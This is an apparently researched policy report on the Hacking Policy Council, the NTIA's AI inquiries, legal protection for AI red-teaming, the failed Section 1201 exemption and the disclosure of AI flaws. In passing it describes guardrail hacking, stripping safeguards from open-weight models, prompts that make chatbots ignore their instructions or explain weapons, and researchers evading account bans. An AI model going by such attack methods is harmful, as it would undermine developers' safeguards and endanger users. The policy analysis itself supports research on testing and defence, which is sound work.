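# The Hacking Policy Council and the NTIA's inquiries into AI accountability and open-weight models

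## What did the NTIA ask about AI, and did the Hacking Policy Council answer?

The Hacking Policy Council is not known to have responded to either of the US government's two inquiries into AI accountability and open-weight models. The Council is an industry group that seeks legal protection for people who look for flaws in computer systems. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on technology policy and cannot issue binding rules on AI, ran both inquiries. In 2023 it asked the public how to hold AI developers accountable, and in 2024 it asked whether the government should restrict models that anyone can download. The Council sent its views on closely related matters to other bodies, including the US Copyright Office and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards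 and guidance.

This finding is based on the Council's own list of its work and web searches for its name, not on a search of the NTIA's two dockets (the online files that hold the comments), so a submission could still exist.

### The 2023 request on accountability

The NTIA published its first request for comment on AI in the Federal Register (2023), the US government's daily journal of notices, on April 13, 2023. Anyone could answer its 34 questions in writing until June 12. The questions were about AI assurance, meaning evidence that lets outsiders judge whether an AI system is legal, effective, safe and otherwise trustworthy. The NTIA (2023) compared such evidence to a financial audit, which creates trust in a business's accounts.

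Much of the notice concerns audits. The NTIA observed that the word has no standard definition but often means an external review of a system against accepted benchmarks, while "assessment" often means a company's internal review. Independent audits range from "white box" audits, in which the company opens its models and processes to the auditor, to "black box" adversarial audits, in which outsiders test the system without the company's help. Security researchers test ordinary software in much the same way as these outsiders, and both groups may breach a product's terms of service or a law against unauthorized access if they test without permission.

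Several of the 34 questions relate to that kind of work. In question 24 the NTIA asked about the main barriers to independent audits, "whether cooperative or adversarial", and in question 21 it asked what keeps information from outside examiners and which policies might ease researchers' access. Question 27 was about legal obstacles, including terms of service, contracts, nondisclosure agreements and trade secrets. In question 15c the NTIA gave liability waivers as an example of a practice that might make credible audits easier, and in question 30b it raised the possibility of regulation that focuses on access for auditors and researchers. It named cybersecurity in question 11, which was about the lessons to draw from accountability in that and other fields, such as privacy and finance.

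The NTIA asked no question specifically about flaw disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it. The closest was question 23, on how to communicate audit results to different audiences. The NTIA mentioned bounties, or payments for finding flaws, only in the background section, in a list of measures that commentators had suggested. It cited a 2020 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues to extend bounties to safety, bias and privacy problems in AI, and a 2021 Twitter contest to find bias in one of the company's algorithms. Commenters did not have to answer every question, so a security group could have answered only these few.

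The NTIA received over 1,440 comments, according to its report on the inquiry, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024). About 1,250 came from individuals and about 175 from organizations. Roughly 48 percent of the organizations were from industry, 37 percent were advocacy nonprofits and 15 percent were research bodies. *Where are the good policy ideas?*, an analysis by Imbue, an AI company that had also commented, divides the organizations into 52 corporations, 31 industry groups, 76 nonprofits and 27 academic groups. A filing by the Council would probably have been counted as one of the 31 industry groups.

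### The 2024 request on open-weight models

The second inquiry began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to consult the public on "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are widely available, and to report with recommendations. The NTIA published nine questions, most with several parts, in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26, 2024, and took comments until March 27.

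The order defines a dual-use foundation model as an AI model trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, meaning without people labeling the examples. The model must have at least tens of billions of parameters and apply across a wide range of contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) repeats an example from the order that falls within the Council's field, a model that enables powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically.

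Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what a model produces from a given input. Some developers keep the weights private and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights. The NTIA said that other people can then customize the model, including by removing its safeguards, far more cheaply than they could train one from scratch. It also said that they can run the model on their own machines without sharing data with the developer, and that the developer can no longer see how people use the model or take it back. A hosting site can delete its copy, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control.

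Outside testers of a closed model have to use the developer's interface and accept its terms, and the developer can suspend their accounts, whereas testers who have the model's weights don't need an account. Flaws are harder to fix once the weights are released, though, because a corrected version doesn't change the copies people already have.

In question 5f, the NTIA asked which components of a model have to be available, and to whom, for people to "analyze, evaluate, certify, or red-team the model." It also asked about methods for auditing weights (5g), evaluations that could help determine the risks or benefits of a release (5a), and the possible gains for safety and security from making weights available (3b). In 5d, it asked whether there was any way to regain control of weights already in circulation, and how reliable and costly that would be. In 6a, it asked for lessons from open-source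 software, where outside inspection of published code has a long history. As in 2023, none of the questions dealt with how a person who finds a flaw should report it.

The NTIA counted 332 comments in response. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* gives the number as 362.

### The Council and what it wants

The Council launched on April 13, 2023, the day the NTIA's first request was published, though nothing indicates the timing was deliberate. Its parent body, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, also announced a separate nonprofit that day, the Security Research Legal Defense Fund, to help pay for lawyers for researchers who get into legal trouble over good-faith work. Google provided seed money for the fund, according to SiliconANGLE's *New initiatives seek to promote favorable environment for good-faith security research* (2023).

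Bugcrowd, Google, HackerOne, Intel, Intigriti and Luta Security founded the Council. By November 2026 its advisory committee also included people from Microsoft and Trend Micro. HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti connect companies with outside hackers, so they stand to gain commercially if the law becomes friendlier to such work. HackerOne (2023) described the Council's purpose as winning better protection for good-faith research and wider use of disclosure programs.

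Good-faith research is testing that aims to find and fix flaws and takes care to avoid harm. Researchers often have no contract with the company whose product they test, and the Council argues that outdated laws expose them to liability. One remedy is a safe harbor, a promise or legal rule that protects researchers who follow stated conditions. HackerOne had already written a standard version that its customers could adopt. In flaw disclosure, the researcher reports a flaw to those who can fix it and, in some cases, later to the public. A company may set up a vulnerability disclosure program to receive these reports and may add a bug bounty that pays for valid ones.

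In traditional security, a red team imitates an attacker and tries to break in. AI red-teaming is structured testing of an AI system to find flaws of any kind, including those unrelated to security. It would count as a finding, for example, if a hiring tool ranked résumés differently when only the applicant's name changed. The developer's own staff can do this work, but it is independent testing only if the developer neither employs the testers nor hired them for the task.

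Neither SiliconANGLE nor HackerOne mentioned AI when describing the Hacking Policy Council's launch. The Council's current goals, however, include making the legal environment more favorable to AI red-teaming and defending the practice against new legal restrictions. The Council described many of its members as deeply involved in deploying, testing and red-teaming AI systems in its comments to NIST on Executive Order 14110.

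### The evidence on the filings

The Hacking Policy Council keeps a public list of its work. On November 14, 2026, the list had 24 entries for 2023 and 2024, including comments to NIST, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Coast Guard and New York State's health department. None of them mentions the NTIA, nor does any entry for 2025 or 2026. Seven of the 24 have AI in their subject. The table lists those seven alongside the dates of the two NTIA inquiries.

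| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 13, 2023 | NTIA publishes its first request; the Council launches |
| June 12, 2023 | First request closes |
| December 12, 2023 | Council: recommendations on legal clarity and liability protections for AI red-teaming |
| December 21, 2023 | Council: comments on a copyright-law exemption for generative AI research |
| February 2, 2024 | Council: comments to NIST on AI testing and red-teaming |
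| February 26, 2024 | NTIA publishes its second request |
| March 19, 2024 | Council: reply comments on the copyright-law exemption |
| March 27, 2024 | Second request closes |
| August 9, 2024 | Council: comments on the UK's AI cybersecurity code of practice |
| September 9, 2024 | Council: comments to NIST on misuse risk for dual-use foundation models |
| October 10, 2024 | Council: comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, on a proposed reporting rule for developers of advanced AI |

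The Council's newness may explain the gap in 2023. It was two months old when the NTIA's request closed, and the first AI entry on its list came six months later. Apart from the launch press release, the only document it lists from the comment period is a May 17 joint letter to the Treasury's sanctions office about vulnerabilities. Newness does not explain the gap in 2024. By then the Council was filing on AI regularly, and it sent its reply comments on the copyright exemption eight days before the NTIA's 2024 deadline. It is unclear why the Council would have passed over a request in which the NTIA asked explicitly about red-teaming.

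The list looks fairly thorough. It includes the launch press release and an August 2023 workshop at DEF CON, a large annual hacker convention, where the Council taught security professionals how to send official feedback to policymakers. It probably would not omit a formal comment to a federal agency. But an organization's list of its own work can be incomplete, and the Council may have signed a joint letter that another group submitted. A comment from the Council might also be listed under a person's name, as Imbue found with some organizations' comments to the 2023 inquiry, which the docket listed under the individual who sent them.

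The dockets, which are public on Regulations.gov as NTIA-2023-0005 and NTIA-2023-0009, would show whether the Council commented, but they have not been searched. Goodman points to an index of everyone who commented in the first. The notes to the NTIA's two reports also cite individual comments, but the Council's absence from them would prove little, since the NTIA did not have to cite every organization that wrote in. The Council's name does not appear in the first 36 notes of Goodman's report. The more than 300 later notes have not been checked, nor have the notes to the 2024 report on open weights.

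Companies with ties to the Council took part in the first inquiry. Imbue lists Google and Microsoft among the corporations whose comments mentioned NIST, and Goodman cites a comment from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among many that stressed privacy and data protection. The companies filed on their own behalf, so their comments do not establish the Council's positions, and Microsoft was not a founding member. HackerOne (2024) commented separately on AI testing, but to NIST. *Insights & Research*, the publications page of the Council's parent body, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, carries comments to NIST, the Treasury and New York State, some of them from other groups that the Center hosts. The search did not cover member companies' comments on the second inquiry.

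Other security specialists answered the 2023 request. Trail of Bits (2023), a security firm that was not among the council's founders, sent recommendations based on its experience auditing critical software. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a group that works on flaws in AI systems, filed on June 12, the closing day (Anderson, *ARVA Response to the NTIA AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*).

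The NTIA may have come across the Council's arguments through the Copyright Office's review of exemptions to Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Section 1201 forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works, and the Office reviews the exemptions every three years. It must consult the NTIA throughout, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) noted. The Council's filings of December 2023 and March 2024 on generative AI research were part of this review. Davidson (2024), in *Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Rulemaking*, gave the Office the NTIA's views on each proposed exemption, so NTIA staff had reason to read the Council's filings. But those filings were addressed to the Copyright Office and were not part of the NTIA's inquiries into AI accountability and open-weight models.

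## What has the Council said about red-teaming and independent testing of AI?

The Council wants outsiders who act in good faith to be able to test AI systems for bias and other harmful output, as well as security flaws, without facing legal action. It argued for this mainly in comments to NIST and in the Copyright Office's review of Section 1201, between December 2023 and August 2024.

### Two meanings of red-teaming

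Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used "AI red-teaming" to mean almost any structured search for flaws in an AI system, including discriminatory output and unforeseen behavior. Testers would often imitate an attacker, as a traditional red team does, but the definition did not require it.

Harley Geiger and Tanvi Chopra of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law discussed the difference in a 2023 post on the order. The Center published the post under its own name, but Geiger also represented the Council before the Copyright Office, so it is a fair guide to the Council's thinking. They argued that the order's definition of red-teaming was broad enough to include penetration tests (authorized attempts to break into a system), bug bounties, disclosure programs and automated scans. They warned against conflating these activities, which share a purpose but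 use different methods. The definition mattered because the order required developers of the most capable models to report their red-team results to the government. Unless NIST narrowed the term in its guidance, a company could have run a fairly shallow test and reported that it had red-teamed its model.

Geiger and Chopra welcomed what they called guardrail hacking, which means checking whether a model will break its developer's rules, for example by giving abusive or discriminatory answers. Geiger and other Council members had served as judges at a public guardrail hacking event at DEF CON in 2023. Geiger and Chopra complained that the order left out independent researchers. They wanted agencies to include these researchers as well as authorized testers, and to extend the legal protections for security research to guardrail hacking where they did not fully cover it.

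The Council then addressed the subject under its own name. Its *What We Do* page lists a document dated December 12, 2023, titled *AI red teaming – Recommendations for legal clarity and liability protections*. In its February 2, 2024, comments to NIST, the Council called testing a key safeguard against poor security, discrimination, bias and inaccuracy, but described it as only one part of a program that should also include risk assessment, vulnerability management and incident response plans. A test can show that a chatbot gives discriminatory answers, but someone still has to judge how serious the problem is, fix it and deal with any harm it has already done.

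Mitchell (2024), in *Security group weighs in on testing, red-teaming aspects of NIST role*, reported that the comments also stressed the distinction between security and non-security testing. The distinction matters legally because the main protections for independent researchers were written for security research.

### One researcher and three legal risks

Suppose a researcher tests whether a chatbot gives worse housing advice to people of one race than another by opening an account and asking many versions of the same question. The developer notices and suspends the account, and the researcher opens another to finish the study. Geiger gave a similar example at a Copyright Office hearing on April 17, 2024, and the NTIA (2024) quoted it in its letter to the Office.

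The most immediate problem is the developer's terms of service, a contract that may forbid users to bypass safety measures or send too many requests. The Council argued in its December 2023 filing that a researcher who accepts such terms may be agreeing not to do the research at all. If a researcher breaks the terms, the developer can close the account and might also sue. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes how Reid Southen was banned from the image generator Midjourney after he reported early results from a study of whether it reproduced copyrighted pictures. He opened two more accounts to complete the project, and the company banned those too and kept the subscription fees. It also added to its terms a warning of legal action against users who try to infringe other people's intellectual property.

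Section 1201 could make the same conduct more serious. The software behind a chatbot is at least partly copyrighted, so if a suspension counts as a technical lock, opening a new account might count as getting around it. The Copyright Office has exempted good-faith security research from Section 1201 since 2015. A researcher looking for a flaw that exposes users' data could try to rely on that exemption, but a racial difference in housing advice is not clearly a security flaw.

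The third risk comes from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which prohibits access to a computer without authorization. A developer could argue that a banned user has no authorization. The NTIA noted, however, that courts have refused to apply the law to ordinary disputes over user agreements. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Act. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer and a member of the Council's advisory committee, said that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*). HackerOne had asked the department for similar protection for research into AI trustworthiness. Even with that protection, a company could still sue, because the policy covers only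 criminal charges.

The gap between the two kinds of researcher may be smaller than the Council suggested. The security exemption applies only to lawfully acquired devices or to systems whose operator has authorized the work. Someone testing an online chatbot against its operator's wishes would struggle to meet either condition, whatever kind of flaw they were looking for.

### The Section 1201 case

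The case began when Jonathan Weiss petitioned the Copyright Office for an exemption to study bias in generative AI models. Weiss proposed no legal wording and did not take part in the hearing, and the Council developed much of the detailed proposal. In its filing of December 21, 2023, it asked the Office to extend the exemption to research on other harmful outputs and on non-generative AI. It first used the phrase "AI alignment research," then switched to "trustworthiness" in its reply of March 19, 2024. NIST uses that term in its framework for managing AI risk, and a group of researchers from MIT, Princeton and Stanford also preferred it.

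The Council based its draft on the security exemption. Researchers would have to work solely in good faith, in an environment designed to avoid harm, and could not use the results in a way that made copyright infringement easier. They would also need a lawfully acquired device or authorization from the system's owner or operator. The draft stated that the exemption would not be a defense under other laws, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

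The Council argued that the research was fair use, a copyright doctrine that permits some copying without a license. It said that researchers would copy very little, that they were interested in how the code worked rather than in any creative expression, and that their papers would not compete with the AI system. If they helped the developer correct flaws, the system would become more valuable. The Council did not think asking developers for permission was an adequate alternative, because it would reduce the independence, volume and diversity of testing.

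In its March reply, the Council named three kinds of technical lock that researchers run into: account requirements, rate limits (caps on how many requests a user can make in a given time) and safeguards that stop a model from producing certain content. As a fallback, the Council asked the Office to say so if it did not consider these to be locks under Section 1201.

Film, music, video game and news publishers opposed the exemption, as did ACT, an app industry association, and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They considered it far too broad because manufacturers were putting AI into televisions and disc players, so an exemption for any device "on which an AI system operates" might let people break the copy protection on films. The opponents also argued that the Council had not shown which digital locks blocked researchers, and that the real obstacle was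 the terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to change. They thought it was too early to make rules for such a new technology, and that any rules should come from lawmakers.

The supporters had help from within government. The Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum on an August meeting with the Office, quotes a letter from the Justice Department's computer crime section. The department favored protecting good-faith research into harmful AI output and acknowledged that the security exemption might be too narrow to cover it. Senator Mark Warner urged the Office to consider widening that exemption to include safety flaws such as bias. The NTIA supported an exemption based largely on the Council's wording.

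Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights and head of the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full, according to the Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Perlmutter accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but she concluded that Section 1201 was not the obstacle to it.

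Perlmutter reasoned that an exemption from Section 1201 would not stop a company from suspending anyone it likes from a chatbot it runs on its own servers. She also relied on the meaning of the statute, which protects an access control only if users need to apply information or a process, with the copyright owner's authority, to get access to the work. A password meets that test, but most district courts have held that someone who logs in with valid credentials has not circumvented anything, even if they were not supposed to have them. Perlmutter therefore found that opening a new account after a ban is not circumvention. A rate limit does not meet the test, because users don't have to supply anything to comply with it. She reached the same conclusion about safeguards, because the system processes a prompt that produces forbidden output in the same way as any other prompt.

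Perlmutter also found the evidence of harm thin. The Council had cited an academic study in which researchers ran only a small experiment on Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, because they risked suspension. Perlmutter accepted that the restrictions had limited their work, but nothing indicated that fear of Section 1201 had. Southen had finished the Midjourney project despite the bans. More than 350 researchers and professionals had signed an open letter about the deterrent effect of companies' policies, but they complained of account suspensions and legal threats together, so it is unclear from the letter how much Section 1201 contributed. Perlmutter did not insist on proof of lawsuits or threats, but she expected at least one concrete example of research abandoned because of the section, and the supporters had none.

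Another weakness of the Council's draft was that it required the system operator's authorization when the researcher did not have the device, yet almost all the examples in the record involved operators who did not want the research. Perlmutter pointed out that a researcher who has the operator's authorization doesn't need an exemption. The NTIA had noticed the same problem and deleted the requirement from its version. Perlmutter said she would have had significant reservations about that change because it would have let people use other companies' servers without any legal right, possibly at considerable cost to those companies.

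The NTIA agreed with the Copyright Office that opening a new account, breaking the terms of service and getting past a rate limit were unlikely to violate Section 1201. But the NTIA considered it circumvention to induce a model to reveal confidential instructions that its developer had trained it to withhold, and Perlmutter did not. They also disagreed about deterrence. The NTIA argued that Section 1201 discourages research even where a contract already forbids it, because the penalties under the section can be much heavier. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker if the section does not apply to most of the research.

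Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* (2024) reported that Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, said the refusal was not a judgment on the research. Perlmutter suggested that Congress might act, and invited the supporters to return with better evidence in the next review, which should end in 2027. The Council's list showed no filing for that review as of November 14, 2026.

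Ilona Cohen, in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, welcomed the decision as a clear statement that many common testing methods do not violate Section 1201. The Council got most of what it asked for in its fallback request. But Cohen's summary is a little too strong, because Perlmutter wrote that the section was "unlikely" to apply and limited her findings to the evidence before her, which concerned generative AI services that companies run online. She also warned that breaking into a login system could still be a violation. The researcher in the housing example now has much less reason to worry about Section 1201, but the decision left the terms of service and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act unchanged.

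### Safe harbors from developers

Another approach is to ask developers directly for the protection. Shayne Longpre and more than 20 co-authors proposed this in March 2024, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* summarizes their plan. Developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers, even if the findings were embarrassing. In return, researchers would protect users' privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the developers' business.

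Longpre and colleagues recognized that a promise not to sue was not enough, because a company could still close a researcher's account. They found that independent testers had therefore concentrated on Meta's open-weight models, which can be tested without an account. This is a point in favor of open weights, but going by the Office's description, the Council did not make it in its Section 1201 filings.

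In January 2026 HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard version of such a promise, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to refrain from legal action and to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if someone else makes a legal claim over the authorized work. All three legal risks in the housing example depend largely on whether the developer has given permission, so the safe harbor would help the researcher more than the Section 1201 exemption would have.

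But the safe harbor is voluntary, and HackerOne offers it to its own customers. It also covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a property website builds its housing chatbot on another company's model, the website's adoption of the safe harbor does not bind the model's developer. In 2024, HackerOne described the reverse problem to the Copyright Office, in which developers welcome research but the businesses that deploy their models do not.

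OpenAI and Anthropic have kept tighter control over outside research, according to Johnson. OpenAI selects the members of its red-teaming network and assigns their projects, and some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year. These testers are outsiders, but OpenAI hires them, so their work is not independent testing in the Council's sense. Anthropic accepts reports from people it has not hired, but expects them to do no more than is needed to prove that a vulnerability exists. That limit suits security flaws, which a tester can often demonstrate once, better than research on bias, where a researcher may need hundreds of answers to show a pattern.

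### The 2026 appeal to the White House

By 2026 researchers were also using AI models to find flaws in other software. Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, reviewed ten state bills on the most advanced AI and found that none included a safe harbor for this work. The bills regulate developers rather than researchers but could still affect research. Under a Michigan bill, for example, large developers would have to plan for cyberattacks that a model carries out or assists. A cautious developer might respond by blocking legitimate researchers' requests because they can look much like an attacker's.

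The Council's appeal to the federal government, *Securing Super Intelligence Requires Protecting Good-Faith Security Research*, asks "the Task Force" to ensure its recommendations protect legitimate security research and to work directly with the Council and researchers, according to the summary on the Center's website. Judging by the title, this is the Super Intelligence Force, which the White House set up in October 2026. The force is to carry out an agreement between the White House and six leading AI developers, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. Its head, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders create their own body to set safety and security standards. If they do, the companies whose systems researchers want to test could write the rules for that testing.

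On November 14, 2026, the Council's list of its work did not include the appeal, so either the Council published it later or the list is incomplete. The summary mentions only security research, with no request to protect people who test AI for bias or other harmful output. Protecting those testers was the purpose of the Council's 2024 campaign.

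## What has the Council said about reporting flaws once they are found?

The Council wants companies to have time to fix a flaw before information about it spreads, even to governments. It has also told NIST that security flaws in AI and problems such as bias may need different reporting processes. Both positions appear in the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's summaries of the Council's recent comments. Four earlier documents on the Council's list also concern the subject, but little more than their titles and dates has been found. None of the titles or summaries mentions open-weight models.

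### How coordinated disclosure works for software

Suppose a researcher finds that changing one number in a web address lets anyone read another customer's messages. Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher tells the company privately and keeps quiet while it confirms the flaw, writes and tests a fix, and releases an update. No one publishes the details until the update is out. HackerOne defended this sequence as a reasonable compromise in *How EU lawmakers can make mandatory vulnerability disclosure responsible*, a 2023 opinion article in Help Net Security. The company gets time to act, and other developers eventually learn how to avoid the same mistake.

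Secrecy matters in the meantime because a report can help an attacker even if it contains no instructions. The article quotes a standard guide to coordinated disclosure, which warns that a skilled person who knows only that a feature is flawed can find the flaw independently.

HackerOne told the European Commission in its filing *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) Delegated Regulation on Specifying the Terms and Conditions* (2025) that the median time to resolve a vulnerability can reach 52 days. Even when a fix changes only a few lines of code, engineers have to find the right lines and check that the change breaks nothing else. The 52-day figure comes from a 2021 study of HackerOne's own data, so it may not hold for companies that handle reports differently.

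### Why AI flaws fit this process badly

A researcher who finds that a chatbot gives worse housing advice to people of one race, as in the earlier example, may have nowhere to report it. In July 2023, leading AI companies promised the White House that they would encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Almost a year later, the Federation of American Scientists found that few had kept the promise. Some companies paid for reports of security flaws, but few strongly encouraged research on safety. A security team could reasonably reply that it doesn't handle reports about racial bias.

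Even if the developer accepts the report, it has no obvious patch for a biased model. Engineers can correct the code that exposed customers' messages and then confirm that the trick no longer works. They can retrain a biased model or add a filter, but the bias may shrink for the questions the researcher asked and persist for others. To check the fix, someone has to repeat the study and decide how small a difference is acceptable. So it is unclear when the period of secrecy should end.

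It is also less clear why the researcher should keep quiet at all. Publishing the housing study would do little to help an attacker, and it would warn people who are getting bad advice. A prompt that makes a model explain how to build a weapon is different, because anyone who reads it can use it.

Such a prompt may also work on several companies' models. A researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed, but telling all of them makes a leak more likely. Software companies face a similar problem when their products share a flawed component, but they can usually all install the same fix, whereas AI developers may each need to find their own.

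Flawed copies of open-weight models also remain in circulation after a fix. Old copies of ordinary software stay in use too, but most of their users would prefer the safer version, whereas someone who wants a model to give dangerous answers has a reason to keep the flawed one. Disclosure can still warn businesses that run the model to replace it or add their own safeguards.

### The Council's advice on NIST's Cyber AI Profile

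The Council addressed part of this problem in comments on NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, which applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Disclose.io dates the comments to February 2026 on its *Advocacy and Activism* page. The project promotes safe harbors, and its members helped launch the Council.

According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Council asked NIST to separate cybersecurity risks from broader concerns about trustworthiness, such as bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). The Council's reason was that organizations find, confirm, fix and disclose the two kinds of problem differently. It wanted NIST to recognize that companies may need different processes for different AI flaws, while keeping to established practices for coordinated disclosure.

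The Council also supported extending bug bounties from ordinary software vulnerabilities to AI-specific flaws, and asked for protections for researchers who conduct "authorized, good-faith testing". The word "authorized" would exclude research done against a developer's wishes, although the wording may be the Center's rather than the Council's.

HackerOne filed its own *Comments on NIST Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* on January 29, 2026. It asked NIST to name bug bounties explicitly and suggested adding them to the part of the framework that covers risks reported by outsiders and through coordinated disclosure. That would have given companies using the profile a specific reason to consider a bounty.

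Separate processes make sense for the housing study and the exposed messages, but some findings are harder to sort. A prompt that makes a customer service chatbot ignore its instructions might produce only an insult or might reveal another customer's records, and the researcher may not know which when writing the report. A company could avoid the problem by taking all reports at one address and sorting them afterwards, which would be compatible with the Council's request. It is unclear whether NIST has adopted any of the Council's suggestions.

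### A common process for AI flaws

The 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposed a more uniform system. It grew out of a workshop led by Stanford, MIT and Princeton, and HackerOne took part and helped write it. Cohen and Sherrets of HackerOne summarized the paper in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, saying that developers' own tests can miss serious flaws and that outsiders bring a wider range of expertise.

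Under the proposal, researchers would report AI flaws in a standard format and follow clear rules of engagement, and a safe harbor would protect them. A central hub would collect and analyze the reports and share them among organizations. A researcher who found a prompt that defeats several models' safeguards would not have to find the right contact at every company, and developers could check their own models against the report. Cohen and Sherrets also favored bounties for AI flaws and pointed to a program that HackerOne had supported with Anthropic.

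They called their general approach "default to disclosure", borrowing from the disclosure programs that companies already run for software. HackerOne sells such programs, so it has a commercial interest in the idea, but flaws that recur across models do seem to need a shared reporting channel.

The hub would be a valuable target for attackers because it would collect working prompts for getting dangerous answers out of AI models. In November 2025, HackerOne warned the European Commission of the same problem with collecting reports of unpatched vulnerabilities in one place. The hub could hold back details until developers had responded, or accept only less sensitive findings at first, but Cohen and Sherrets did not explain how it would protect the reports.

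### Early reports to governments

In *Escaping the Doom Loop*, Google said it was seeing the first laws to require private disclosure of vulnerabilities to governments, and that it had helped found the Council because it was important to get those laws right. The Council lists a June 2023 statement on disclosing vulnerabilities to governments.

The European Union was then debating the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for products with digital components. The draft gave manufacturers 24 hours to report an actively exploited vulnerability to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Details would then go to national response teams and market regulators. In its article for Help Net Security, HackerOne objected that reports shared with 27 governments would attract attackers, and that nothing adequately prevented government agencies from exploiting the flaws themselves. It pointed to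 China, where a 2021 law requires companies to promptly report vulnerabilities to the government, and studies suggest the state uses the reports for intelligence.

HackerOne made four recommendations:

- Unless there has been a significant security incident, companies should have enough time to reduce the danger before they must report.
- Authorities should secure the information and share it only with those who need it.
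- Agencies should not use it for other purposes, such as surveillance.
- The law should distinguish flaws found in good-faith research from those that criminals exploit.

HackerOne also feared that companies would stop inviting outside researchers, since each flaw the researchers found could create a duty to report it. That concern was somewhat overstated, because the 24-hour rule applied to flaws that attackers were already using, and most flaws researchers find would not qualify.

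The Council joined an industry statement against immediate reporting of unpatched flaws, according to the same article. In October 2023, more than 50 security experts made a similar case to EU officials in R Street Institute's *Coalition letter urging reconsideration of the vulnerability disclosure requirements*. They warned that dozens of government agencies would have access to information about unpatched flaws. The underlying principle, given in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Balancing risk*, is that as few people as possible should know about a vulnerability until a fix exists.

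The EU kept the reporting duty. Manufacturers must report to a national response team, which passes the information to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. The Commission then drafted rules on when a team may delay passing it on. In late 2025, the Council commented that the draft could force disclosures that weaken security, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Cybersecurity Coalition HPC Comment on EU CRA Delegated Act on Delaying Dissemination*.

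One ground for delay was that a fix or user guidance would be ready within 72 hours. The Council wanted a more flexible limit because manufacturers often need longer. It supported a second ground, which applies when the report came through coordinated disclosure. It asked for a broad reading of a third, which applies when the information is detailed enough for someone to build an attack. It also warned that governments might use the reports for intelligence or surveillance, and noted that most EU countries had no law or formal policy on how agencies may use them.

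HackerOne went further in its own filing. It wanted the delay to remain available for as long as the manufacturer was actively working on a fix, and wanted manufacturers to be able to delay reports to ENISA too.

The argument for early reporting is strongest when criminals are already exploiting a flaw. Withholding a report no longer keeps the flaw from all attackers, and a response team that knows about it can tell hospitals or utilities to switch off the affected feature until a patch arrives. An early report may still alert other attackers, so the Council's request for secure handling and limits on government use is reasonable. HackerOne's open-ended extension is harder to defend, because a slow manufacturer could say for months that it was working on a fix while its customers in other countries had no warning.

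### Reports of dangerous AI capabilities

A government may need to know about an AI problem that the developer cannot fix alone. If a model turns out to be very good at breaking into the software that runs water systems, the developer can restrict access to the model, but other models may soon have the same ability, and only the software's makers and the utilities can repair the systems.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposed an early-warning system for dangerous AI capabilities. Developers and others who found one would send evidence to a coordinator, under voluntary or mandatory rules, and the coordinator would pass the important reports to people who could investigate and prepare defenses. The system resembles coordinated disclosure, except that defenders would hear about the problem before anyone had a remedy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS),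 which published the proposal, also wanted developers to set up procedures for receiving reports from independent researchers, modeled on those for software vulnerabilities.

The Council had two chances in the fall of 2024 to comment on reporting in this area. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a draft issued in July, dealt with the kind of model the NTIA had asked about in its open-weights inquiry. The Council's September 9 comments on the draft are therefore the most likely of its filings to discuss open-weight models, though their title does not mention them. HackerOne sent separate comments the same day. In January 2025, NIST published a second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which included an appendix on misuse in cyberattacks.

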